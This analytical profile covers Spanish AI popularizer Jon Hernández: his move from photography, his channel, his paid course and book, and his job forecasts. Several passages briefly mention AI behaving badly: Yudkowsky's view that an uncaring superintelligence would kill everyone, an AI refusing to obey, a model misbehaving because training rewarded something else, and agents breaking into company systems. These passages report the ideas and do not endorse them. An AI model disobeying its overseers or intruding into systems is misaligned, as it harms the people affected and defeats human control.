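# Jon Hernández: career and public work of a Spanish-language AI popularizer

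## What did Jon Hernández do before AI, and why did he change career?

Jon Hernández is a Spaniard who explains artificial intelligence (AI) to the general public. The Spanish-language press calls him a *divulgador*, or popularizer. He was a photographer before he turned to AI in 2023, and his YouTube channel had more than 800,000 subscribers by November 2026, according to Hadad's article for the Argentine news site Infobae, *Los riesgos de la IA y el futuro del empleo* (2026).

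The main account of the change is Morales (2026), *No usar IA es más riesgoso para tu empleo que usarla*, an interview that Infobae published on 27 October 2026. According to the interview, Hernández came across an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Time* in 2023 and started reading about AI. He sold all his cameras about two years before the interview, around the autumn of 2024. That was roughly a year or more after he opened the channel, so he seems to have kept his equipment well after he began explaining AI in public. It is unclear how much he still worked as a photographer in that time.

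### The article in *Time*

Morales does not give the article's title, but the magazine and year fit Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which *Time* published on 29 March 2023. The magazine's author note described him as an American decision theorist (someone who studies how a rational agent should choose) who led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He had worked since 2001 on aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Aligning it means making it pursue what people actually want.

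Yudkowsky was answering an open letter published the same day. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Business Insider reported 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky thought six months would be better than nothing, but he refused to sign because he thought the signatories understated the danger and asked for too little.

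His own argument is about what happens once AI becomes smarter than people, which he took to be a different problem from AI that merely matches them. Nobody knows how to make such a system care about human beings, he wrote, and one that does not care about them will use the world, people included, for whatever it does want. He expected that the most likely result of building it under anything like current conditions would be the death of everyone on Earth. He allowed that people could in principle build such a thing and survive. But they would need scientific insights that they did not have, and they would have to get it right the first time, since a fatal mistake teaches nobody anything. (A reader who thinks that engineers can make advanced AI safe by trial and error, as they did with aircraft, will part company with him here.)

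Because of his forecast, Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He wanted states to shut down the big computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and enforce the cap even if that meant bombing a data center that broke it.

This is an odd starting point for someone who now advises companies on adopting AI. Hernández evidently became interested in the subject without accepting the demand to stop, though he kept some of the alarm. He told Hadad that in 2023 his channel was already reporting scientists' warnings that AI was moving too fast and could cause problems.

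### "Not a voluntary change"

Hernández told Morales that his career change was not voluntary ("No fue un cambio voluntario"), but the rest of his answer suggests that AI had not put him out of work. He said he did not feel that he was running from anything, and that he was going to be the photographer who used AI to take work from other photographers.

At first, he meant to stay in photography and use AI to beat the competition. He calls the change involuntary, presumably because AI then displaced the photography it was meant to support, though he may also mean that photography stopped paying. His account calls for some caution because he was looking back after three years, in an interview where his main message was that people should take up AI before their rivals do, and the story of a photographer who planned to get in first suits that message very well.

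His publisher, Editorial Planeta, gives a different account in the press sheet for his first book, *La hostIA que viene* (2026). According to the author biography there, he began explaining AI in 2023 "casi por casualidad" (almost by chance), and he likes to describe himself as a normal person who saw early that AI would change society radically and decided to train himself in it. The biography doesn't mention photography, Yudkowsky or the sale of cameras.

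The two versions are compatible, since he could have come across the article by chance and decided to study AI without deciding to give up his profession. But they leave different impressions. Planeta was selling a book to general readers, who can imagine copying an ordinary person who taught himself. A professional who set out to use AI against his own colleagues is a less reassuring figure.

According to a third account, the speaker page *Jon Hernández Vallve* from DES, a business technology fair in Spain, he went in just two years from researching AI on his own to helping thousands of people and companies. The page lists his talk for Wednesday 11 June, which must be 2025, so the two years began in mid-2023, consistent with the other accounts. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three accounts probably come from Hernández.

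### Which photographer?

A Jon Hernandez worked as a commercial photographer and photography teacher in Barcelona, with clients that included Samsung and Land Rover, according to *Jon Hernandez*, a profile by the monitor maker BenQ. Another profile, also titled *Jon Hernandez*, by the photographic paper company Ilford, adds a 2018 nomination for the Hasselblad Masters, a photography prize. Ilford also named him its first "Ilford Master" from Spain in a press release. His name and profession match those of the AI popularizer, but neither company mentions AI or gives the second surname, Vallve, that appears on the DES page, and it remains unconfirmed whether he is the same person.

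### Training

No available source documents formal training in photography, computing or AI. He may still have some, since short biographies for a book or a conference often leave out degrees. Editorial Planeta and DES describe private study.

The titles and roles that others have given him do not show what he studied. Spain's public broadcaster, RTVE, introduced him as an "experto en inteligencia artificial" on the page for a radio programme of 7 June 2026, *'La hostIA que viene', amigos de lo ajeno y un cinemista*, but gave no qualification. Hadad notes that he also directs a master's course in AI at BIG School.

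Hernández told Morales that in January and February 2026 he built his own AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. He used OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents, and gave up ChatGPT and Claude for a while. He went back to them once they had their own agents.

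## How has his audience grown, and what paid work has come with it?

Hernández's YouTube channel, La Inteligencia Artificial, had passed 800,000 subscribers when Morales interviewed him in October 2026, and Hadad gave the same figure 17 days later. Even if he opened the channel on the first day of 2023, it gained an average of more than 17,000 subscribers a month. Its growth may have been very uneven, since a channel can gain most of its audience in a few bursts when a video spreads. Without a dated count from 2024 or 2025, it is impossible to tell whether his did.

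Earlier descriptions of his audience are vaguer. In June 2025 DES billed him as one of the most popular AI communicators in Spain, without giving a number. Editorial Planeta's press sheet for his book, which came out in May 2026, said the channel received millions of views a month. Views are arguably a better measure than subscribers, who may no longer watch, but "millions" is imprecise. With 800,000 subscribers, two million views a month would be 2.5 per subscriber, and twenty million would be 25. Planeta also links to his Instagram account, @jonhernandezia, without a follower count, and lists no TikTok account.

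### What he publishes

The channel covers AI news and shows viewers tools they can use, according to DES. Hernández also has a podcast in which, according to Hadad, he interviews researchers, business people and other prominent figures about AI's progress, opportunities and risks.

For news and demonstrations, Hernández relies on his own judgement of which announcements matter and which tools work. Interviews suit someone who came to the subject recently and on his own, because the guest supplies the expertise and the host mainly needs to know what the audience doesn't understand yet.

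The practical videos must also go out of date quickly. Hernández told Morales that his biggest surprise since 2023 came in December 2025, when models started using tools and real agents appeared. He saw another jump in mid-2026, with Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work. A ChatGPT demonstration from 2023 is not much help after these changes, so a channel like his has to keep publishing to stay useful.

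### Guest appearances and headlines

Hernández also reaches audiences through other people's programmes. On the podcast Roca Project, he said that the biggest mistake people make with ChatGPT is to use it like Google, because AI models sometimes invent things. He also said that people should treat AI as a colleague who works beside them, not as a monkey tied to the desk that gets the chores they don't want. El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, based an undated article on the remark about Google.

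The Spanish technology site Genbeta based an article on even less material. *Jon Hernández, experto en IA* (2026) is mostly about one short stretch of an interview on Uri Sabat's podcast, *La fórmula del éxito*, and links to the video at two hours and four minutes. The headline quotes him as saying that within two years fluent use of AI will decide who keeps a job. In the article itself, the quotation is that in two years anyone who is not fluent in AI will be out of the labour market. An editor seems to have reworded him but kept the quotation marks. The new wording is milder, if anything, but the limits he set appear only further down. He was speaking of Spain, said it might happen sooner elsewhere, and made an exception for jobs that don't involve a computer. To its credit, Genbeta tells readers that the deadline is his personal forecast.

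A worse case is El Destape's *Jon Hernández, experto en IA* (2026), from another Argentine outlet, which files the article under *Frases*, its tag for quotations. The headline is that science will advance more in the next ten years than in the previous hundred. In the longer quotation below it, Hernández attributes this view to "very important scientists", so the headline turned his report of other people's opinion into a forecast of his own. El Destape also wrote that his statement had shaken the scientific world, which seems unlikely for something he said he had heard from scientists. (He did make a bolder forecast in his own name in the same article, that within ten years medicine will be able to cure or at least treat every disease.)

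The four articles appeared within 18 days, three of them in Argentine outlets. Infobae published Morales's interview on 27 October 2026, El Destape followed on 4 November and Genbeta on 9 November, and on 13 November Infobae ran Hadad's article about his appearance on Infobae's podcast, *La Fórmula*. The podcast has no evident connection with Sabat's similarly named show. In her first question, Hadad introduced him as one of the biggest AI popularizers "de la región", as if he were a Latin American figure.

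It is unclear how many viewers these appearances bring him. Headlines give him free publicity among people who would never search for a channel about AI. His audience also influences his press coverage, since both Infobae writers cite his subscriber count when they introduce him.

Public radio gave him a different audience. He presented his book on *Cruce de cables*, a technology programme on Spain's national radio, on 7 June 2026, 11 days after publication. In its short summary, RTVE misnamed him Jon Fernández, the name of the programme's video game contributor. The programme listed him and the book again on 23 August, according to RTVE's *'La hostIA que viene', obsolescencia programada y nanomáquinas en la sangre*. That may have been a second interview or a repeat of the first.

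His reach now extends to technical organisations. On 29 September 2026, the Spanish research and technology centre Tecnalia published an interview with him on its blog, titled *El futuro no será de quien más sepa de inteligencia artificial*. The interview covers what AI does for people and organisations and which abilities remain human. Tecnalia offers its own AI services, so it presumably wanted his audience or his way of explaining things more than his technical knowledge.

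Genbeta, El Destape, El Cronista and RTVE call him an expert. Tecnalia calls him a popularizer, and so does BIG school in its list of teachers, even though the private school sells his course and would gain the most from a grander title.

### Talks and advice to companies

His best-documented talk was at DES on 11 June 2025. DES's *How AI is changing the world and therefore your company* (2025) lists it as a 20-minute session in the main auditorium, in a part of the programme for chief executives and other leaders. According to the summary, companies already use AI and gain productivity from it, but most treat it as just another tool when it is really a cultural shift. That view also suits a consultant's business, because a company that expects a cultural shift is more likely to hire somebody to guide it than one that sees AI as a tool and can buy a licence and hand out a manual.

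DES does not state a fee, and people often speak at trade fairs for the publicity, so he may have spoken unpaid. The speaker page lists him as the founder of a company called "Inteligencia Artificial". That could be a registered business, or it could be the name of his channel, entered on a form that required speakers to name an employer.

Hadad describes Hernández as an adviser to companies on adopting new technologies, and Editorial Planeta says he also advises individual professionals. Neither names a client or a price. Planeta also mentions courses and gives a link to a teaching site under his own name, separate from the master's course he directs for BIG school.

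### The BIG school master's

BIG school started in 2018 with marketing courses and keeps close ties to a marketing agency, BIGSEO. It now claims more than 30,000 students in over 50 countries, including more than 12,500 on its master's courses, but doesn't say how many study AI. The details of Hernández's course come from BIG school's *Plan de estudios Máster de inteligencia artificial* (2025), a sales brochure and syllabus that the school has since updated with figures for 2026.

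The school aims the course at a wide range of people, including marketers, designers, programmers, new graduates, company directors and complete beginners. Students get new modules each week, work through them at their own pace and sit an exam at the end. They keep access to the material for life and can send questions to tutors for six months.

The syllabus gives lesson counts for most modules. Added up by subject, they come to 432:

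| Part of the course | Lessons |
|---|---|
| Chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude) | 57 |
| Office software | 30 |
| AI agents | 81 |
| Automating tasks | 61 |
| Images, video and voice | 86 |
| Law and ethics | 5 |
| Building AI into a company | 34 |
| Marketing | 63 |
| Starting a business and the job market | 15 |

A few modules have no count, among them the introductions and three on building apps by describing them in ordinary language. Even without those counts, the course clearly focuses on using products, most of them commercial and many of them recent, and spends little time on how the underlying models work. That fits Hernández's view. He told Morales that trying to understand why the technology works is a waste of time, because tomorrow it will work differently, and that people should ask how it affects them and how they can benefit from it.

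His course has only five lessons on privacy, regulation and ethical dilemmas, and more than twelve times as many on marketing. That balance is harder to reconcile with his public statements, such as his remark to Hadad that people are creating a technology they do not understand. He may well raise the dangers in his introductory modules, where the syllabus lists an overview of AI's impact.

Hernández teaches or co-teaches ten of the more than 40 modules. He covers most of the introductions and the best-known chatbots, with 22 lessons on ChatGPT, 11 on Claude and 9 on Gemini, plus 10 on ChatGPT's agents. He and the school's chief executive, Romuald Fons, also share five lessons on starting a business. Other people teach most of the technical material, including the 30 lessons on OpenClaw, the program Hernández used to build his own agents.

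BIG school promises results "in just 3 months" and more than 240 hours of material. Finishing it all in that time would take about 18 hours a week, a lot on top of a full-time job. The course costs €1,797 in one payment or €1,997 in three. Students in Spain can also make 12 monthly payments of €180.41, about €2,165 in total. There is a 15-day guarantee.

BIG school's course is almost certainly not an official degree. An official master's in Spain has the words *Máster Universitario* in its name and goes through formal verification under a 2021 royal decree. Universidad Pontificia Comillas' *Impreso solicitud para verificación de títulos oficiales* (2025), for example, is a 30-page application for a *Máster Universitario* in AI. BIG school issues its own certificate and never describes the course as official. For another €121, students who finish can request a certificate from Universidad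 Isabel I, a private online university. BIG school calls this certificate a university qualification, but not an official one.

A fairer comparison is with the continuing-education master's degrees that Spanish universities sell outside the official system. Universidad de Alcalá's *Máster de Formación Permanente en Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning* is also online and costs €5,900, more than three times BIG school's price. It carries 60 European credits, each normally representing 25 to 30 hours of work, so it takes at least 1,500 hours against BIG school's 240. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because credits include private study and BIG school may be counting only its own material. Somebody who wants to build AI systems would learn little of what they need from BIG school's 22 lessons on ChatGPT, though a year of deep learning is more than an office worker needs to save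 time on reports. Both courses are called a "máster", however, and someone who buys BIG school's because of that word could be disappointed.

### *La hostIA que viene*

Planeta published Hernández's first book on 27 May 2026. The title is a pun on *hostia*, which means the communion wafer but is also colloquial Spanish for a hard blow, so *la hostia que viene* is roughly "the wallop that's coming". The capital letters at the end of *hostIA* spell IA, the Spanish abbreviation for artificial intelligence. Planeta also uses *hostia* to mean a blow in its synopsis, which promises reasons to worry about the *hostia* that is about to land on everyone. The title may also have a positive meaning, since something that is *la hostia* can be amazing, and the book also promises enormous benefits.

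According to the synopsis, AI is already replacing jobs, raising productivity, giving people emotional support and leaving millions outside the system. Hernández aims to describe the world that will follow within a few years. RTVE also lists creativity and everyday life among the subjects, and its August listing adds education. Morales focuses instead on what will happen when an AI refuses to obey. That question is much closer to the Yudkowsky article that got Hernández started. It hardly appears in the publisher's copy, where the main message is that readers must adapt.

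Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. Planeta wanted to sell it, and the radio programme had its author in the studio to present it, so neither is a reliable guide to how well he argues. RTVE praised the book's rigour in its August listing, but it did so while announcing the interview.

### Selling what he recommends

Hernández tells people to learn AI, and he makes part of his living by teaching it. On Sabat's podcast he gave Spanish workers two years to become fluent, and for €1,797 BIG school offers to turn them in three months into the AI specialist that companies are looking for. He also sells companies advice on adopting AI, and he told Morales that people are more likely to lose their jobs because their boss rejects AI than because their boss favours it.

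These interests are public. BIG school puts his name and title in its brochure, and Hadad mentions the master's, the consulting and the book in her introduction, though as credentials rather than as a possible conflict of interest. But Genbeta reported the two-year deadline without mentioning that he directs an AI course, which readers of that story would want to know. It is unclear how openly he discusses these interests with his viewers, or whether any company pays him to feature its products. A sponsorship could matter more than the course because it would give him a reason to prefer one tool over another.

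Hernández's financial interest does not make his advice wrong, just as a driving instructor can be right that someone should learn to drive. His videos are free, and anyone can follow his tip about ChatGPT without paying for a lesson. Some of what he says is even bad for his business. If future AI will work differently, a course on today's products will date quickly, so BIG school has to promise constant updates.

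His financial interest in selling courses matters most when he makes claims about urgency. People can accept that AI is important and still put off learning it for years, but a deadline gives them a reason to sign up now. His forecasts about how soon workers must act therefore need evidence from someone who isn't selling a course.

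## What does he say about AI and jobs, and how well does it hold up?

Hernández warns people about AI and also tells them to use it. According to Hadad, he warns that people are creating a technology they do not understand and developing it ever faster without enough regulation. He also worries about cybersecurity and thinks this is a decisive moment for humanity. Throughout his interview with Morales, he advised people to take up AI before everybody else does.

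### Do the warning and the advice fit together?

Believing that the world is rushing into AI is mostly compatible with believing that people should learn it, because an office worker who refuses to use it will not slow down any laboratory and may lose out to a colleague who uses it.

When many people follow the advice, they speed up the development that Hernández already considers too fast. Their subscriptions help pay for the next models, and companies that adopt AI push their competitors to do the same. AI laboratories reason in a similar way when they refuse to slow down because a rival would get ahead.

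Regulation could break that pattern, and Hernández complains that there is too little of it. But according to an undated El Cronista article, he also told the Spanish newspaper 20minutos that AI will not slow down and that the only option is to prepare. If regulation could slow AI down, preparing would not be the only option. Perhaps he only meant that workers should not count on politicians to save their jobs, which is sensible enough.

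It is unclear when he expects AGI or how likely he thinks people are to lose control of AI. In his book he asks what happens when an AI refuses to obey, but his press interviews are mostly about work and everyday life.

His remarks about whether a boss's ignorance of AI endangers or protects workers are harder to reconcile. In the Morales interview, he said the boss to fear is the AI "denialist", because layoffs will fall on the companies that failed to apply the technology. But on Uri Sabat's podcast, as Genbeta reports, he said that people who know little about AI are lucky that their bosses know even less, and that a boss who knew what Hernández knows would already have replaced them.

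Both could be true at different times. A company that ignores AI may keep all its staff for now, then have to cut jobs when cheaper competitors take its customers. But the employees of an enthusiastic boss are not obviously safer, since they may lose their jobs earlier. Their prospects depend on whether the company grows enough to need the people whose tasks it has automated. That will vary between companies, and Hernández's rule about bosses doesn't account for it.

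### "Could replace" and "will replace"

In the 20minutos interview, Hernández said that in 2026 AI would be able to replace any job done on a computer. He probably said this in 2025, because he spoke of 2026 as the future and predicted that AI would be able to do any remote job as well as a person in about a year.

He used the Spanish verb *podrá*, "will be able to", so his claim was about what AI can do, and it could come true without anyone being fired. He also cautioned that AI could not yet do anybody's whole job. Elsewhere in the same interview, though, he moved towards a claim about employment, saying that jobs done from home could disappear in less than a year, including customer service, technical support, content writing and even administrative work. He said that interns would go first, because companies give them the simplest tasks, and that the transition will be inevitable if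 AI can do the work faster and without errors.

AI agents improved a great deal in 2026 and can now do much of many computer jobs. But the forecast was about "any job", without exceptions. A job usually includes finding out what a client really wants, noticing when the instructions are wrong and taking responsibility for the result, and an AI that can do most of the tasks may still be unable to do all of that. The forecast is probably false as he worded it, though it was a better guess than many readers must have thought at the time.

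By November 2026 he was making a different forecast, that Spanish workers had two years to become fluent in AI. The date of Sabat's interview is not established, but if Sabat recorded it shortly before Genbeta's article, the deadline falls in late 2028.

This forecast is about what employers will do and, unlike the earlier one, it accounts for the delay between an invention and its use. Hernández pointed out that some companies still don't use Excel and some delivery drivers still ask for a signature on paper. He expects AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, such as cost, company culture or a boss who is "a dinosaur". He thinks this gives people time to catch up.

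His own examples count against the deadline. Microsoft released Excel in 1985, and if some companies have managed without it for four decades, some will surely still employ people in 2028 who are not fluent in AI. A weaker version of the prediction, that employers will prefer applicants who use AI well, seems likely to come true and may already be true in some offices. At least in Genbeta's account, he doesn't say what "fluent" means, so in 2028 it will be easy to argue about whether he was right.

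The two forecasts are also in tension. If AI can do any computer job as well as a person, being fluent in AI won't protect the jobs of people who work at computers. Fluency helps only while AI still needs people to direct it. Hernández seems to expect that it will, at least for a while, since according to the full title of the Tecnalia interview, the future belongs to whoever directs AI best.

In the 20minutos interview he gave different advice, telling remote workers to train in areas that are harder to automate and recommending creativity, empathy and solving complex problems. For someone choosing a course, learning to run AI agents is a good plan if companies will keep people to supervise them. Otherwise, it would be better to train for a job such as nursing.

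He makes less allowance for delay when he talks about medicine. According to El Destape, he defended his forecast that all diseases will be cured within ten years by saying that progress is exponential and that humans are bad at dealing with that. But hospitals and regulators can be slow too, and new treatments must be tested in patients, whose bodies respond no faster than before. He expects AI to shorten those trials, but his forecast is still odd given that he allows for slow adoption in offices that don't use Excel.

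### Have the jobs disappeared?

Remote jobs did not disappear within the year Hernández gave them. Many people still work from home in customer service, technical support and administration. If he was forecasting job losses, he got the speed wrong. Employment figures can't refute him if he was forecasting only what AI could do, because companies may be slow to use AI they could already buy.

His prediction that AI would hit interns and other beginners first seems to hold up better. Economists in the United States have found an employment gap between young people in the jobs most exposed to AI and other workers. A job's exposure is the extent to which AI could do its tasks, and exposed jobs have not necessarily been lost. The gap can open without anyone being fired if companies hire fewer beginners, and part of it may have causes other than AI, such as a weak economy.

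Some evidence counts against the part about interns, though. In December 2025, the Spanish business newspaper Expansión reported that the consultancy EY was not cutting back on junior staff (Mateos, 2025). EY takes on about 1,000 interns a year and keeps 85% of them. A partner said that EY still looked for the same profile in juniors but that their daily work had changed. This is one employer's account of itself, from before the year Hernández was forecasting, and a firm that needs graduates to apply has no reason to tell them it is losing interest. Still, it shows how AI could take over interns' tasks without replacing the interns.

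To support his advice, Hernández would need evidence comparing workers who are fluent in AI with similar workers who aren't, and a gap between age groups doesn't show that. If anything, the age pattern is awkward for his argument, because people in their early twenties are probably more used to AI than their older colleagues, yet they are the ones who seem to be having trouble. Fluency may help an individual get ahead of other applicants but do little for beginners as a group when there are fewer jobs to apply for.

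To his credit, Hernández doesn't blame young people, many of whom studied programming because adults told them it was the future. He told Morales they are right to be angry because "les hemos jodido" (roughly, "we've screwed them over"). But he also said that anger won't help, and that they shouldn't let what they have already invested in their training hold them back. He tells 45-year-olds not to hide from AI and says it will affect even people of 60. That last point may be true eventually, but so far the evidence of harm is much weaker for older workers.

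### The printing press

Hernández uses history to argue for adopting AI early. He told Morales that the cities that adopted the printing press first grew 60% faster than the others, a result he credits to the economist Jeremiah Dittmar. Every city eventually adopted it, he said, so people can either take up a technology first and gain an edge or do it later, "dragged along by the tide".

The figure is genuine. Dittmar has summarised the result of his paper, *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), as 60% faster growth between 1500 and 1600. He compared population growth in cities where printers had set up presses by 1500 with growth in otherwise similar cities without presses. The 60% refers to the rate of growth, so the early cities did not end up 60% larger. If a city without a press grew by 30% over the century, a similar city with one would have grown by 48%.

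Dittmar checked whether printers had chosen cities that were going to do well anyway. He found that the printing cities had not been growing faster before the press arrived. He also used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg developed his press. Printing spread outwards from there, so a city's distance from Mainz affected how early it got a press, and he argued that the distance otherwise had little to do with its prospects. The results held up, which is good evidence that printing helped cities to grow.

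It is much weaker evidence for what an employee should do. Dittmar's explanation is that printing spread useful knowledge, including the arithmetic and bookkeeping merchants needed, and that cities with presses became more attractive places to live. People could gain from that without using a press. A carpenter who moved to a printing city may have done very well, while a scribe who was a lifelong resident may have lost his trade. A citywide average doesn't separate them, and it can't show whether the first scribes to learn printing did better than those who learned it later.

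Books were also expensive to transport in the 1500s, which helped keep the benefits of a press local. Anyone with an internet connection can use a new AI model on the day it comes out, so an early user's lead may last months rather than a century. And part of what Hernández promises workers is an advantage over other workers. Unlike the benefits of literacy to a city, that advantage shrinks as more people take his advice.

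The example applies better to governments, and perhaps to companies, since a company is also a group of people who can benefit from each other's knowledge. It supports the claim that a place that refuses a major technology may fall behind, which is closer to his claims about bosses than to those about employees.

### The objections of Spanish specialists

In September 2026 several Spanish specialists publicly rejected the more dramatic warnings about AI, though none of them is known to have named Hernández.

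Three of them spoke at a briefing for journalists on 18 September, and SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) is the organisers' account of it. Ramón López de Mántaras, who founded the AI research institute of Spain's national research council, said talk of AI killing everyone is partly marketing, partly distraction and partly an attempt to avoid responsibility. He argued that describing AI in human terms makes it seem more autonomous and powerful than it is, which impresses investors and customers. Senén Barro, who directs a research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, said there is currently no basis for claiming that we are on the brink of an existential risk.

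The academics want people to look at harms that are already here. *Distracción, ‘marketing’ y cero responsabilidades* (Villarreal, 2026), a report on the briefing from the Spanish science news agency SINC, sums up the talk of extinction as a smokescreen for immediate problems. AI agents had recently broken into real companies' systems, and the report mentions an OpenAI incident that affected Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The academics want people to call such attacks cybercrimes and want the companies that develop the models to be directly liable for them.

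Much of this agrees with Hernández. Barro is worried about cybersecurity and the lack of a regulatory framework, both of which Hernández raised with Hadad. Barro compared AI companies to car makers who keep adding engine power while nobody improves the roads, the signs or the drivers' training. SMC Spain also notes that the EU's AI regulation does not explicitly mention agents, which is a fair example of rules falling behind, although general rules may still apply to them.

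The third speaker, Nuria Oliver, who directs the AI research institute ELLIS Alicante, arguably comes even closer to his warning. She said these tools can behave dangerously in ways nobody foresaw, even when nobody is using them to carry out an attack. That is one of the better reasons for saying that people don't understand what they are building.

Cristian Canton, who used to lead AI work at Meta and now heads AI research at Spain's national supercomputing centre, sees it differently. He told del Castillo (2026) in *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, an interview for the news site elDiario.es, that AI is not going to kill us all. He thinks the real risk is misuse by people with bad intentions. If so, the priority is to keep powerful systems away from criminals, but that won't be enough if Oliver is right that a well-meaning user can also set off an attack.

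The main disagreement with Hernández is about what to do. López de Mántaras said that slowing AI down is not enough and that developers should build more specialised systems that people can understand and control. Barro said the companies, not AI, are getting out of hand. They want to change the technology and the firms that make it, while Hernández mostly takes both as given and tells individuals to adapt. His advice is useful to a worker with rent to pay, but it doesn't address what the companies do.

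López de Mántaras's complaint about human terms also applies to the question in Hernández's book about an AI that refuses to obey, because "refuses" suggests a will. A model might equally fail to follow an instruction because its training rewarded something else, and that could be just as dangerous.

Hernández has exposed his audience to this view. According to Cotec (2026), a Spanish innovation foundation, López de Mántaras was a guest on his podcast on 3 April 2025, where he insisted that AI is software and that "intelligence" is the wrong word for what it does. He proposed "advanced information processors" instead. Hernández has also interviewed Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI who now warns of its dangers. The interview took place on 8 May 2026, according to Sur's *La inteligencia que inquieta*, an essay on a Colombian site.

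The closest Hernández comes to a reply is his remark to Hadad that scientists were already worried in 2023 and that the subject has only recently gone viral. He was answering a question about why leading figures in AI had begun to distance themselves from it, not responding to the Spanish academics. The remark weakens the charge that the warnings are marketing, since some of the early ones came from people with no AI product to sell, and Yudkowsky wanted to close the industry down. But companies can use even a sincere warning to make their products look powerful, and a warning isn't right just because it was made three years ago. The remark also doesn't provide the evidence Barro asked for that the danger is close.
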